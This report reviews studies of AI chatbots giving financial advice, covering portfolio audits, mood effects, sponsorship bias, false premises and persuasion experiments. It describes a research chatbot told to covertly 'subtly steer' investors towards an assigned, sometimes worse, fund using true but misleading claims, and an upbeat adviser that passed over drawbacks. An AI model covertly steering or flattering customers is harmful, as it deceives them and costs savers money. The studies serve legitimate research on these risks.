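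Risk tolerance is a client's willingness to take risks. A suitable recommendation also depends on her capacity for risk, meaning how much she could lose without serious harm. If the customer with £20,000 called herself "moderately aggressive", an answer based mainly on that description would put most of her money into shares. The table shows how a suitable answer would account for her other circumstances, with some figures added for illustration.

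| Fact about the customer | What a suitable answer does with it |
|---|---|
| She accepts risk | Considers shares, but only for money she can leave invested |
| She owes £4,000 on a card at 24% | Uses £4,000 of her savings to pay it off first |
| She needs £12,000 for a house deposit next spring | Keeps £12,000 in cash, because a 30% fall in share prices would cost her £3,600 and leave no time to recover |
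| She spends £1,500 a month and has no other savings | Keeps the last £4,000 as a reserve, which would last under three months |
| She is 34 and has a steady job | Suggests shares for what she saves after buying the house |

None of the £20,000 should go into the fund, however willing she is to take risks. A customer would struggle to detect this failure in a single reply, because the reply can mention her age and deposit even if neither affected the percentages. An auditor can detect it by sending the same profile twice with one fact changed. If removing her deposit leaves the portfolio the same, the model wasn't using that fact. The profiles stated every fact, so this failure is different from not drawing out a customer's preferences in a live conversation.

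Relying heavily on one fact can be reasonable. For tax-advantaged accounts, GPT-4o put 84% of its weight on whether the client was saving for education, which makes sense because one of the options was an American college savings plan that is little use to other clients. Risk tolerance also deserves a lot of weight. Ross and Lo acknowledge that Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles, found the same reliance on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo reply that people misjudge their own tolerance and tend to overstate it when markets are rising.

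The test also had some artificial features. The model had to put all the money into the 20 products, which didn't include repaying debt, so it couldn't give many indebted clients the best advice. Varying the traits independently can also produce unrealistic clients, such as one with a tiny income and millions in savings.

This may explain why Choukhmane and colleagues found that advice sensibly grew more cautious as customers' age increased. Older people who write to a chatbot are more likely to say that they are near retirement and worried about losses. A model that responded only to such remarks would still give older people safer portfolios on average. But it would fail unusual customers, such as a cautious 25-year-old or a 34-year-old who likes risk but needs her money in the spring.

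Requiring the models to search the web helped only in part. The portfolios became more diversified, but those from the GPT-5.4 models also became more alike across clients. The weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash allocation fell from 82% to 42%, but its weight in the share allocation fell only from 88% to 81%. When search was optional, the models used it for none of the clients, or for 0.7% if the prompt encouraged it.

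### The same odds, a different choice

Irrelevant material can also affect advice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, May 2026), eight OpenAI models from the GPT-4o (2024), GPT-4.1 (2025) and GPT-5.4 (2026) families played an investment game after looking at photographs. In each of a game's six rounds, a model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that gained or lost $10. The stock was either good, gaining in 75% of rounds, or bad, gaining in 25%. The model wasn't told which kind it had, but it saw the result of every round and could learn from it.

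The game has a correct answer, which depends on the probability *p* that the stock is good. If the stock has gained in *k* of *n* rounds, *p* is 1/(1 + 3^(*n* − 2*k*)). This is 75% after one gain in one round and 90% after two in two. The stock's expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, which beats the bond only when *p* is above 80%. A player who dislikes risk should require a higher probability.

Before each choice, the model saw one of 691 photographs and described the memories it brought to mind. The instructions stated that the photograph had nothing to do with the investment. Volunteers had rated how positive each photograph was, and Zheng sorted the ratings into ten bands. Each step up to a more positive band raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The headline figure of 16.8 points multiplies this by ten, but there are only nine steps from the bottom band to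 the top, so the full difference is about 15 points. The models' stated probability that the stock was good moved by only about 0.03 points per step and stayed close to the correct value.

A model could therefore give a plausible explanation for either choice. Suppose it correctly estimates a 60% chance that the stock is good. After seeing a cheerful photograph, it might pick the stock and explain that the odds are favourable. After a gloomy one, it might pick the bond and explain that a certain $3 is better than a gamble. Both explanations use the correct probability and omit the photograph. The bond is the right choice, however, because the stock's expected payoff at 60% is only $1. The models in the experiment answered only "stock" or "bond", so whether they would explain themselves this way is untested. If they did, a reviewer who checked the stated probability would find nothing wrong.

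The models also chose the stock far more often than their own stated probabilities justified, even when Zheng removed the photographs or told them to use only the probability. They seem to have been bad at turning probabilities into decisions, which may have been a bigger problem than the photographs. Whether the photographs affected only the choice depended partly on timing. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the photograph, it shifted slightly too.

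People asking about savings may well mention a divorce or a promotion in the same conversation, though few will attach a photograph of a crying basketball player. Some of what they mention is relevant to their finances, but its mood is not. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5.4 models and stronger when a model reported low confidence.

Zheng also gave GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, extra training on invented text. A version trained on cheerful financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, compared with 34% for one trained on gloomy news. For versions trained on restaurant reviews, the figures were 51% with positive reviews and 42% with negative ones. A bank that trains a model on its own marketing material might therefore unintentionally make it more likely to choose risky investments, although nobody tested that directly.

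### Popular shares and costlier funds

Some errors probably come from the models' training data. In *Biased echoes*, a study in *PLOS ONE*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini, in the versions available around mid-2023, how to invest $10,000. The hypothetical investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old, with a low, medium or high tolerance for risk. They repeated each combination ten times with each model, which produced 270 portfolios, and compared these with a single low-cost global stock fund.

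American companies made up over 93% of the shares the chatbots recommended, compared with 59% of the benchmark. Over half the money went into individual companies or actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments to try to beat the market. The portfolios also leaned towards technology companies and recently popular shares, and had higher annual charges. Winder and colleagues suggest that the models favour whatever the English-language media write about most.

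A world share fund is an odd standard for a cautious 50-year-old, who should probably own some bonds. Copilot scored worse on the study's measure of concentration because it put over 46% of cautious investors' money into government bonds. The prompt also asked for a ticker symbol for each investment, which may have encouraged the models to list individual companies. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulations, investors who held individual shares had only 2–3% of their wealth in them. The improvement could come from newer models or from differently worded questions, and the two studies don't show which.

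Over the next 18 months, the portfolios from ChatGPT and Gemini did about as well as the benchmark after adjusting for how much their value fluctuated, while Copilot's did worse. Technology shares rose strongly in this period, so the result is weak evidence of how the same portfolios would do in a technology slump.

Asking ChatGPT for better advice had mixed results. Charges did not fall significantly when the user said they didn't want to pay any management fees. A broader instruction to avoid poor diversification, concentration and active management cut the American share to about 80%, the active share by over 32 percentage points, and annual charges by just over 0.06 percentage points, or about $6 on $10,000. However, customers who can write that instruction already know most of what they need from the advice.

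A request to invest responsibly raised the share of active investments by over 29 percentage points and increased charges, but it did not improve the portfolio's average rating for environmental and social performance.

About 95% of the recommendations carried a disclaimer, so the "consistent disclaimers" the FCA requested in 2026 were already close to standard in 2023. The advice itself was fairly assertive. Winder and colleagues think users are likely to follow such advice despite the warnings, but their study included no users.

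GPT-5.2 often named particular funds when the user hadn't asked for any, and Vanguard products appeared in 6% of its replies. De Silva told Blumberg that such suggestions were reasonable, but that developers may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products. The audits found no evidence that anyone had paid for these recommendations. Payment would create a stronger reason to steer customers towards costlier products.

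Researchers, including Wu and colleagues in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), have begun to test how models handle the conflict of interest created by sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on such recommendations with twelve models, including the old GPT-3.5. A user request of about 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) removed the sponsorship effect in every model tested, except when the sponsored product was itself harmful.

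That is encouraging. In the savings example, a table of charges would show that one of two identical funds costs £140 a year more. But the customer has to know to ask, and she is most likely to ask when she already suspects something. A chatbot told by its operator to promote a fund may also respond differently, and experiments with customers would need to test this.

### A wrong figure in the question

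AI tools can miss mistakes in a customer's question that a good adviser would correct. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings or investment account. The real allowance was £20,000. Which? reported that ChatGPT and Copilot both failed to notice the mistake. Both gave advice that could lead someone to pay in too much and break the tax authority's rules (Business Companion, 2025).

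An ISA provider would normally stop a customer from paying in more than £20,000, but it cannot see what she has paid into ISAs with other providers. The chatbots' suggestions for dividing the money might have been sensible for a customer who really had that allowance.

This single question doesn't show how often chatbots accept a false premise, or why. A model may not have the correct allowance, or it may have it and fail to apply it, much as Zheng's models had the odds and still chose badly. An auditor could test which explanation is right by asking for the allowance in a new conversation. If the model answers £20,000 there but plans for £25,000 when the customer suggests it, giving it better facts won't solve the problem.

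The overall scores are harder to interpret. MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025) reports that Perplexity scored highest, at 71%, but the questions also covered law and consumer rights. In another test by Which?, Perplexity and ChatGPT had the lowest accuracy, at 58%, and Gemini had the highest, at 67%. Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a chatbot.

A score also gives every error the same weight. Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal* describes advice from ChatGPT that was generally sound but had two flaws. ChatGPT recommended an account without mentioning that the rate would drop to 2.25% when a temporary bonus ended. It also gave the deposit protection limit as £85,000, which had risen to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. The outdated limit is the more obvious mistake, but a saver with £20,000 is covered either way. The omitted rate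 drop could cost her money every month if she fails to switch accounts.

### Whether newer models repeat the errors

GPT-5.4, the newest model in the studies by Ross and Lo and by Zheng, dates from early 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since. The September 2025 test doesn't show whether today's ChatGPT would spot the false ISA allowance.

Studies that compare older and newer models show mixed results. GPT-5.4 relied less on risk tolerance than GPT-4o and was less influenced by the photographs. But its portfolios were more alike across clients, with an average overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o, on a scale where 1 means identical. Winder and colleagues repeated their main test on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both still favoured American and popular shares, and their portfolios were even more concentrated in a few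 sectors and carried higher fund fees than those of the 2023 models.

Repeating an audit costs little compared with an experiment on people. Winder and colleagues have published their code, and Choukhmane and colleagues designed their method for reuse on later models. A bank could keep a few hundred customer profiles and, whenever its supplier updates the model, run them again, changing one fact at a time. It could then check whether the house deposit still affects the answer before customers use the updated model.

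## Experiments on how customers respond to AI advice

A bank that audits its chatbot learns what advice customers get, but not whether they follow it. To measure how people respond to good and bad advice, researchers give them a choice with a known right answer and randomly vary the advice they get.

These experiments separate accuracy from persuasion. Accuracy is how often advice recommends the right option, and persuasion is how far it moves people towards whatever it recommends. Suppose 60% of customers would pick the better of two funds on their own. If 90% pick it when an adviser recommends it, and only 30% when she recommends the other one, her advice is very persuasive, but these figures don't show how often she is right. Customers who could recognise bad advice would ignore it, so 60% would still pick the better fund when she recommended the worse one.

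### Two fees and one index

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). The experiment used a dominated choice that looks like a reasonable trade-off. In April and May 2026, the researchers recruited 4,198 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. After excluding those who dropped out or failed the comprehension questions, they had 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 played investors and the rest played banks or advisers.

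Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, at 400 units to the pound. She first chose a fixed amount to invest every period, between 15 and 100 units, and the remainder went into an account that paid no interest. She then saw the exact fees of two funds that tracked the same fictitious share index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

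If she invests *x* units a period, Fund A puts *x* − 2 into the index and she keeps 91% of the final value. Fund B puts in *x* − 6 and she keeps 97%. The index multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so the better fund is the one with the larger of 0.91(*x* − 2) and 0.97(*x* − 6). The two are equal when 0.06*x* = 4, so *x* is about 66.7.

| Invested each period | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
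|---|---|---|---|
| 45 units | 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 | 39 × 0.97 = 37.83 | A, by about 3% |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B, by about 2% |

An investor ends up with more in A if she puts in 45 units and more in B if she puts in 100, whatever the index does. With these fees, she can find the better choice by adding them as percentages. On 45 units, A's fees are 9% plus 4.4%, and B's are 3% plus 13.3%.

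One group of 300 investors chose a fund without advice. Another 1,200 had to send at least one message to a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, which had access to the fees and the amount the investor had put in. The chatbot promoted a randomly assigned fund. Its instructions limited each reply to three short sentences and told it to avoid calculations unless the investor asked for a simple one. They also told it to "subtly steer" investors who seemed undecided towards the assigned fund and never to mention that it was committed to one.

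When the researchers asked the model to identify the better fund instead, it was right in 99% of 1,000 trials, so it could do the calculation. It could also promote the worse fund, A, using only true statements that would lose an investor money if she acted on them. For example, it could tell someone investing 100 units that A takes only a third as much from each purchase, so more of her money goes into the market every period.

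The remaining investors talked to a person, who would receive £2.50 if the investor chose the assigned fund. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund. The last column is the first figure minus the second, which measures persuasion.

| Source of advice | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% (nothing promoted) | 63.7% (nothing promoted) | – |
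| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay adviser on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Professional adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The neutral chatbot reduced wrong choices from 36% to 13% when it promoted the better fund and raised them to 66% when it promoted the worse one. For more than half of these investors, getting the better fund depended on a random draw, unknown to them, that decided which fund the chatbot promoted.

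About 29 in every 100 investors who got bad advice from the chatbot chose the worse fund but would have chosen the better one on their own, so this result is close to a direct measure of overreliance.

### Who gains and who loses

The effect depended heavily on how much people invested. Among those above the 66.7 threshold, for whom fund B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A. Among those below the threshold, for whom A was better, 28.1% chose correctly without advice, compared with 74.4% when the neutral chatbot promoted A and 85.6% when the bank's chatbot did.

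The larger investors scored higher on average for financial literacy. According to the University of Bayreuth's press release, *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), the results therefore suggest that AI can persuade financially capable people to abandon choices they would otherwise have got right. That may be true, but most people in both groups chose B without advice (87.7% of the larger investors and 71.9% of the smaller ones). Greubel and colleagues raise the possibility that many simply picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which resembles the annual charge on a real fund. This habit gives the right answer above the threshold and the wrong one below it, so the chatbot may have persuaded some of the larger investors to abandon a rule of thumb that was right only by luck. They lost money either way, but it is then less clear that financial knowledge failed to protect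 them.

The same figures show how often a persuasive chatbot must promote the better fund to do more good than harm. If it does so in a fraction *q* of its conversations, and customers respond as they did in the experiment, the percentage who choose the better fund is 34.4 + 52.8*q*. This exceeds the 63.7% who chose it without advice once *q* is above about 0.55. The threshold is only 0.21 for the smaller investors, because they did so badly alone, and 0.84 for the larger investors. A chatbot that was right three times in four would therefore help the smaller investors a great deal and slightly harm the larger ones.

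An honest GPT-5 mini would probably have helped both groups on this problem, since it found the better fund 99% of the time. The study therefore suggests a benefit of AI advice as well as a risk. Customers who follow a chatbot's bad advice also follow its good advice, and those who know the least benefit the most when the advice is good. A warning that made people less willing to follow any AI advice would protect some of them from the worse fund but keep others from choosing the better one.

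No investor used an honest chatbot, though. The chatbot was instructed to promote one fund in every conversation, even when the screen introduced it as "neutral". The 87.2% figure comes from a chatbot told to promote the better fund and never to waver. A chatbot that explained both sides and expressed some doubt might have persuaded fewer people.

### Telling customers about the bank's interest

The instructions told investors who used the bank's chatbot that another participant was playing the bank and would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make the investors more sceptical, but it had no detectable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% still chose the better one, compared with 34.4% for the neutral chatbot.

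The margin of error on that difference is about eight percentage points, so disclosure may have protected a few investors in every hundred, or none. It did not prevent most of the harm.

The disclosure also didn't tell investors how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. A customer who knows that her bank earns more from Fund A has a reason to look harder at Fund B, but these investors couldn't tell which way to correct. The bank version also changed two things at once. The bank's name may have made the chatbot seem more reliable while the bonus made it seem less so, and the two effects could have cancelled out. A better test would keep the bank's name throughout and, for half the customers, state beside the recommendation which fund pays the bank more.

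Some evidence from other products suggests that a more explicit disclosure wouldn't work much better. According to Greubel and colleagues' summary, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that persuasive chatbots led more people to select sponsored products, and that explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

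It matters which fact a firm discloses. The EU's AI Act generally requires firms to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, which doesn't reveal whose interests the system serves. The FCA has asked AI providers for a different kind of disclosure, disclaimers about how far people can rely on an answer. Neither experiment tested such a disclaimer, but they give reason to doubt that a sentence of small print would change many decisions once a chatbot has made a convincing case.

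### How human advisers compare

The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than the lay advisers, who also had a disclosed interest. Its lead was 9.9 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and 13.6 when it promoted the worse one. In its press release, the University of Bayreuth describes AI as more persuasive throughout than "human financial advisers", but 600 of the study's 800 human advisers were ordinary participants playing the role.

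The other 200 said they worked as financial advisers. The two chatbots together did 6.4 points better than this group at promoting the better fund, a difference that is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. For the worse fund, the gap was 3.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The professionals were barely more effective than the amateurs at promoting the better fund. They seemed noticeably more effective at promoting the worse one, although that difference was also significant only at the 10% level.

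The comparison between people and chatbots is also weak because the researchers ran each version of the experiment on different days, so they did not randomly assign investors to human or AI advisers. In the lay-adviser version, 54% of investors came from Europe, compared with about 45% of those who used the bank's chatbot. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results. The comparison between good and bad advice within each version is more reliable because the type of advice was assigned at random.

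Other experiments also found AI advice at least as persuasive as human advice. Greubel and colleagues cite Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), in which participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. Schoenegger and colleagues tested persuasion separately from accuracy in *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). People took a quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, succeeded more often than paid human persuaders, whether the answer was right or wrong.

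It may not matter much to a bank's customers whether a chatbot is slightly better than a professional or only as good. A bad instruction in the chatbot's prompt affects every customer who asks, while a professional with a bad incentive can mislead only the customers he has time to see.

### What makes the advice persuasive

The AI's advantage could come from better arguments, longer answers, a more convincing tone, or greater consistency across conversations. It could also come from being labelled as AI, if people expect computers to be good at arithmetic. Greubel and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the transcripts of all the chatbot conversations with those of all the human ones.

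The amount of conversation doesn't explain the result. Investors most often sent a single message, whether to a chatbot or a person, and the number of messages did not differ significantly between the two.

The chatbots based their case on fees in 90.8% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 80.5%. The humans more often brought up other factors, such as expected returns, which were identical before fees. Some appealed to the investor's attitude to risk, which was also irrelevant, and those advisers tended to do worse. After the researchers accounted for the kinds of argument used, human advisers still succeeded about 10 percentage points less often than the chatbots.

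The chatbots wrote more and scored higher on a measure of analytical language, while the humans were easier to read and more positive in tone. Longer advice was no more successful, but positive advice was slightly more successful. Accounting for these features therefore slightly widened the gap between AI and human advisers.

Only one measure, persuasiveness, came close to explaining the gap in success between the chatbots and the humans. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each transcript from 1 to 9 and told it to ignore the investor's reactions. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Once the researchers took this score into account, the gap fell from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2.

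This explanation is nearly circular, because it attributes the advice's effect to its persuasiveness without identifying what made it persuasive. The model that did the rating had also written the chatbots' advice, so it may have favoured its own style, although a different company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. When the researchers put the language measures back into the calculation, a gap of 6.3 points remained. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine, so the transcripts can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of that knowledge.

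In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied writing style and source label separately. They took answers from GPT-5.3 Instant to eight financial questions on topics such as credit card debt and emergency savings. They rewrote each answer by hand in two styles, the measured style of a certified financial planner and the chatty style of an online forum, and kept the figures, main reasoning and recommendation the same. The 285 American adults in the study read these answers with the correct source label, a false one or none.

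The planner's style did best, scoring a third of a standard deviation above the AI style on a combined rating of readability, reasoning and fit to the situation. Readers also thought the planner's style was less likely to mislead or cause harm. When participants saw all three versions side by side, 47% ranked the planner's first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. The planner's share was almost the same without labels. An "expert" label mainly made readers think the source knew more, and an "AI" label had no significant effect on any of the four initial ratings.

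This is good evidence that style alone changes people's opinion of financial advice. It doesn't show that style changes what they do, because Kapadia and colleagues asked only whether people would trust the advice and feel comfortable following it. All three versions also gave the same recommendation, which the researchers had checked, so the study can't show whether a professional style makes people more likely to accept bad advice. That question seems more important for banks, since a model can write like a financial planner whenever it is instructed to.

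The AI style came last here, whereas chatbots were very persuasive in the fund experiment, possibly because the human answers differed. Kapadia and colleagues had edited their planner's answers carefully, while the human advisers in the fund experiment were typing into a chat window, and some were much better at it than others. The chatbots' language varied less. They may have been more persuasive largely because they rarely explained anything badly, and not because their best explanations were better than a good adviser's.

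Nobody has yet isolated the effect of consistency or length on a choice between financial products. An experiment could separate the effect of the wording from that of the "AI" or "human" label by having human advisers pass on a chatbot's messages word for word as their own. If investors followed this advice as often as the chatbot's, the wording would explain the gap. If they followed the advisers no more often than before, the label would explain it.

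### Liking the worse adviser

Customers might protect themselves if they could sense that advice was poor, and investors in the fund experiment could do so slightly. They rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

People were less discerning in a smaller laboratory study. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) analysed sessions with 60 participants, who each played invented investors, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. The adviser was Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which asked questions to work out the investor's preferences and then discussed four companies, one at a time. The participant ranked the companies, and the researchers compared the ranking with a financial expert's.

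They used a rank correlation. For four companies without ties, this is 1 − *D*/10, where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of ranks. Identical rankings score 1, a swap of the top two scores 0.8, and a reversed order scores −1.

The AI adviser captured 70% of the investors' preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert who had the same instructions. It roughly matched the expert for two of the three invented investors. For the third, a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies, it captured only 53%, compared with the expert's 89%. Some participants confused growth shares with value shares or made contradictory requests. In other cases, the model recorded preferences that the participant had not expressed.

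Participants' later rankings were worse when the adviser had recorded their preferences incorrectly. Rankings scored 0.11 on average when the adviser had no information about the participants, and 0.31 when it used the preferences it had collected. In the latter group, the average was 0.48 when the adviser had captured more than half of the preferences correctly and −0.23 when it had not.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser that has misunderstood people's preferences actively directs them to the wrong shares. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it, because someone who confuses growth and value shares when answering the adviser's questions may also rank the companies badly, whatever the adviser tells them.

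Participants gave the personalised adviser and the one that knew nothing about them the same average competence score, 5.69 out of 7. The only clear difference was that they thought the personalised adviser provided more of the knowledge they needed.

A separate group of participants compared two versions of the adviser, one told to be extroverted and the other conscientious. Rankings made with the extroverted version scored 0.12, against 0.26 for the conscientious one. Participants were still more willing to use the extroverted version again, rating their willingness at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.89 for the other. Those whose preferences both versions had captured also placed more emotional trust in the extroverted one. It used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious version used more negative and uncertain words.

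The result is only suggestive because this part of the study had just 31 people. The researchers did not report whether the difference in the rankings was statistically significant. Their abstract also mentions greater satisfaction with the extrovert, but that difference was not significant.

A bank should be careful about using customer ratings to improve its chatbot, because this might reward cheerfulness. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could trigger an audit or a human review, in addition to comparing the products themselves. A difference of a third of a point out of five is too small to identify one bad conversation, but it might reveal a faulty prompt when ratings are averaged over thousands of conversations.

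### Pennies, paid participants and a chatbot under orders

The most serious objection to the fund experiment is that investors had very little to lose by choosing the wrong fund. The index rose by an average of 18% a period. At that rate, someone who invested 100 units each time would finish about 22 units better off in Fund B, which is less than 6 pence. Someone who invested 45 units would gain less than 4 pence by choosing correctly. It was sensible to take the chatbot's word rather than do the sum. A customer with £20,000 would lose £400 from a 2% difference and might well check, so the 29-point drop is not a reliable forecast for real savers.

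Having more money at stake doesn't reliably protect people from poor advice. Greubel and colleagues cite Egan's 2019 finding that brokers sold customers investing real money more expensive versions of otherwise identical securities when the brokers benefited from doing so. AI can also influence choices worth more than a few pence. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Field experiments, such as one with a savings bank's customers, come closer to ordinary conditions.

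The participants were also unusual. Their median age was 29, two-thirds had a university degree, and they averaged 3.5 out of 4 on a short financial literacy test. About half of those who used a chatbot in the experiment already used generative AI daily or almost daily. They probably understood the task better than most savers, but they may have been readier to take a chatbot's advice. It is hard to guess which way the results would change with older customers.

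Everyone in the advised groups also had to consult the adviser and made a single choice on the spot, whereas a customer at home can ignore the chatbot, look up the funds or wait a week. This artificial setup probably made the effects larger in both directions.

The researchers told the chatbot to promote the worse fund, so the experiment shows only what a firm could do. Audits of general-purpose chatbots have found no evidence of paid recommendations. Newer models might also refuse such an instruction, which an auditor could easily test. But a bank can produce the same result without intending to mislead. If its app is allowed to discuss only the bank's own funds, a customer will hear a good case for one that charges 0.8% and nothing about a rival that charges 0.1%. The experiment suggests that she may well accept the recommendation of the more expensive fund.

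Greubel and colleagues propose a rule for checking the recommendation itself. A firm should not recommend a dominated product, meaning one that offers the same benefits as another available product and never pays more, unless it records a reason specific to the customer. A computer could apply this rule before the customer sees the answer, without having to judge tone or persuasiveness. The 0.8% fund would pass unless "available" includes other firms' funds. The rule would also miss the customer's credit card debt, because buying a fund before paying off the card is not a dominated choice.

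## Experiments on whether people catch and correct AI errors

A computer can compare fund charges before a customer sees a recommendation, but many errors in AI advice are hard to reduce to a rule, so banks rely on people to catch them. To override the AI successfully, a reviewer must notice the error, know a better answer, have the authority to change the output, and accept the trouble of changing it. An adviser may sense that something is missing from the savings recommendation, but he can't improve it until he finds out about the customer's credit card debt. If his screen only lets him approve or reject the fund, he can't replace it with a repayment. And if every override needs a written explanation while other cases wait, approving the recommendation is easier. Most experiments test only whether people notice errors and know a better answer, because participants usually have full authority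 to change the output and can do so without any trouble.

### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system gets a fraction *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer corrects a fraction *d* of the wrong outputs and spoils a fraction *f* of the right ones, so *f* is the rate of wrongful overrides. Review removes *e* × *d* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*. If every error costs the same, review helps only when

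*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If 50 of 1,000 AI outputs are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong ones fixes 20 and leaves 30. If she also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 correct outputs, she adds 19 new errors, so her 39 overrides reduce the number of errors only from 50 to 49.

The 2% rate of spoiling correct outputs matters so much because there are 19 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. If the bank bought a better system, with only 20 wrong outputs in 1,000, the same reviewer would do more harm than good. She would correct 8 errors and introduce about 20, raising the total from 20 to about 32.

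Errors rarely cost the same, though. In the earlier lending example, a default lost the bank £5,400 and a repaid loan earned it £600. If all 20 corrections stopped loans that would have defaulted, and all 19 wrongful overrides refused people who would have repaid, the reviewer saved the bank £108,000 and cost it £11,400. On these figures the bank should keep her, although they don't count the cost to the 19 people she refused.

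### Explaining a credit decision

The FCA has tested whether explanations help people spot a lender's mistakes. For *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults through Prolific. Participants imagined they were the applicant in five credit decisions, and accepted or challenged each one. They knew an algorithm had helped the lender and could make errors, and they earned money for correct answers.

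The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four types of explanation. The "full list" showed all the data available to the algorithm, the average for past applicants and the source of each item. The "factors used" version showed only the data the algorithm had used, with the importance of each item and whether it helped or hurt the application. A combined version added averages and sources to the factors used. The last version also stated the decision rule. In one message reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule was in effect to accept anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

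Two of the five decisions were correct, and the other three wrongly rejected the applicant. In one of these three, the algorithm used incorrect data, a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In the other two, its logic was faulty. It rejected someone earning £180,000 by looking only at debt collection accounts, and someone earning £280,000 without considering income. The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each decision correctly.

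| Decision | Full list | Factors used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Relied on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

People who saw the full list were slightly less likely to spot wrong data, by only about two percentage points. Belton and colleagues suggest that the false item stood out less because there were more items to look through. The error was easy to find anyway because it contradicted the applicant's profile.

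The full list helped much more with faulty logic. Belton and colleagues think that people who learn how an algorithm works start checking whether it followed its own logic and stop asking whether the logic makes sense. A simpler reason may be that the full list made the applicant's £280,000 income hard to overlook. Everyone could see the income in the profile, but only the full list repeated it in the explanation, beside the average for past applicants (about £43,000 in the published messages). However, this can't explain the effect of the decision rule, which cut detection of the one-factor error from 71% to 59% even though adding it changed nothing else in the combined explanation. The researchers still call their account a hypothesis because they did not design the experiment to test it.

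People who saw the full list were the least confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (72%, against 76–78% in the other groups) and the least likely to say they had enough information. A lender that asked customers which explanation they preferred could easily choose one that made customers worse at finding errors.

People with the full list challenged, on average, 73% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones. These rates gave good results because three-fifths of the decisions were wrong, so the 82% does not show that such people make good reviewers. If only 50 in 1,000 decisions were wrong, the same rates would correct 37 errors and add 48, leaving 61. Review would reduce the number of errors only if more than about 6% of decisions were wrong.

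That calculation is a little harsh, because the FCA counted missing answers as wrong, which inflates the 5% slightly, and because people might challenge less often if they expected fewer errors. A customer who makes a challenge is also only asking the lender to look again, so a mistaken challenge wastes staff time but need not lead to a bad decision. When an employee's override takes effect immediately, nobody checks it first.

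### Estimating who will default

Two older experiments gave participants a task closer to a loan officer's. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 Americans to estimate the risk of default on real loans made by Lending Club in 2015. Each participant read 40 short profiles and gave each a probability of default in steps of 10%. Each estimate scored 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the estimate and *o* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. An estimate of 20% scores 0.96 for a borrower who repays and 0.36 for one who defaults.

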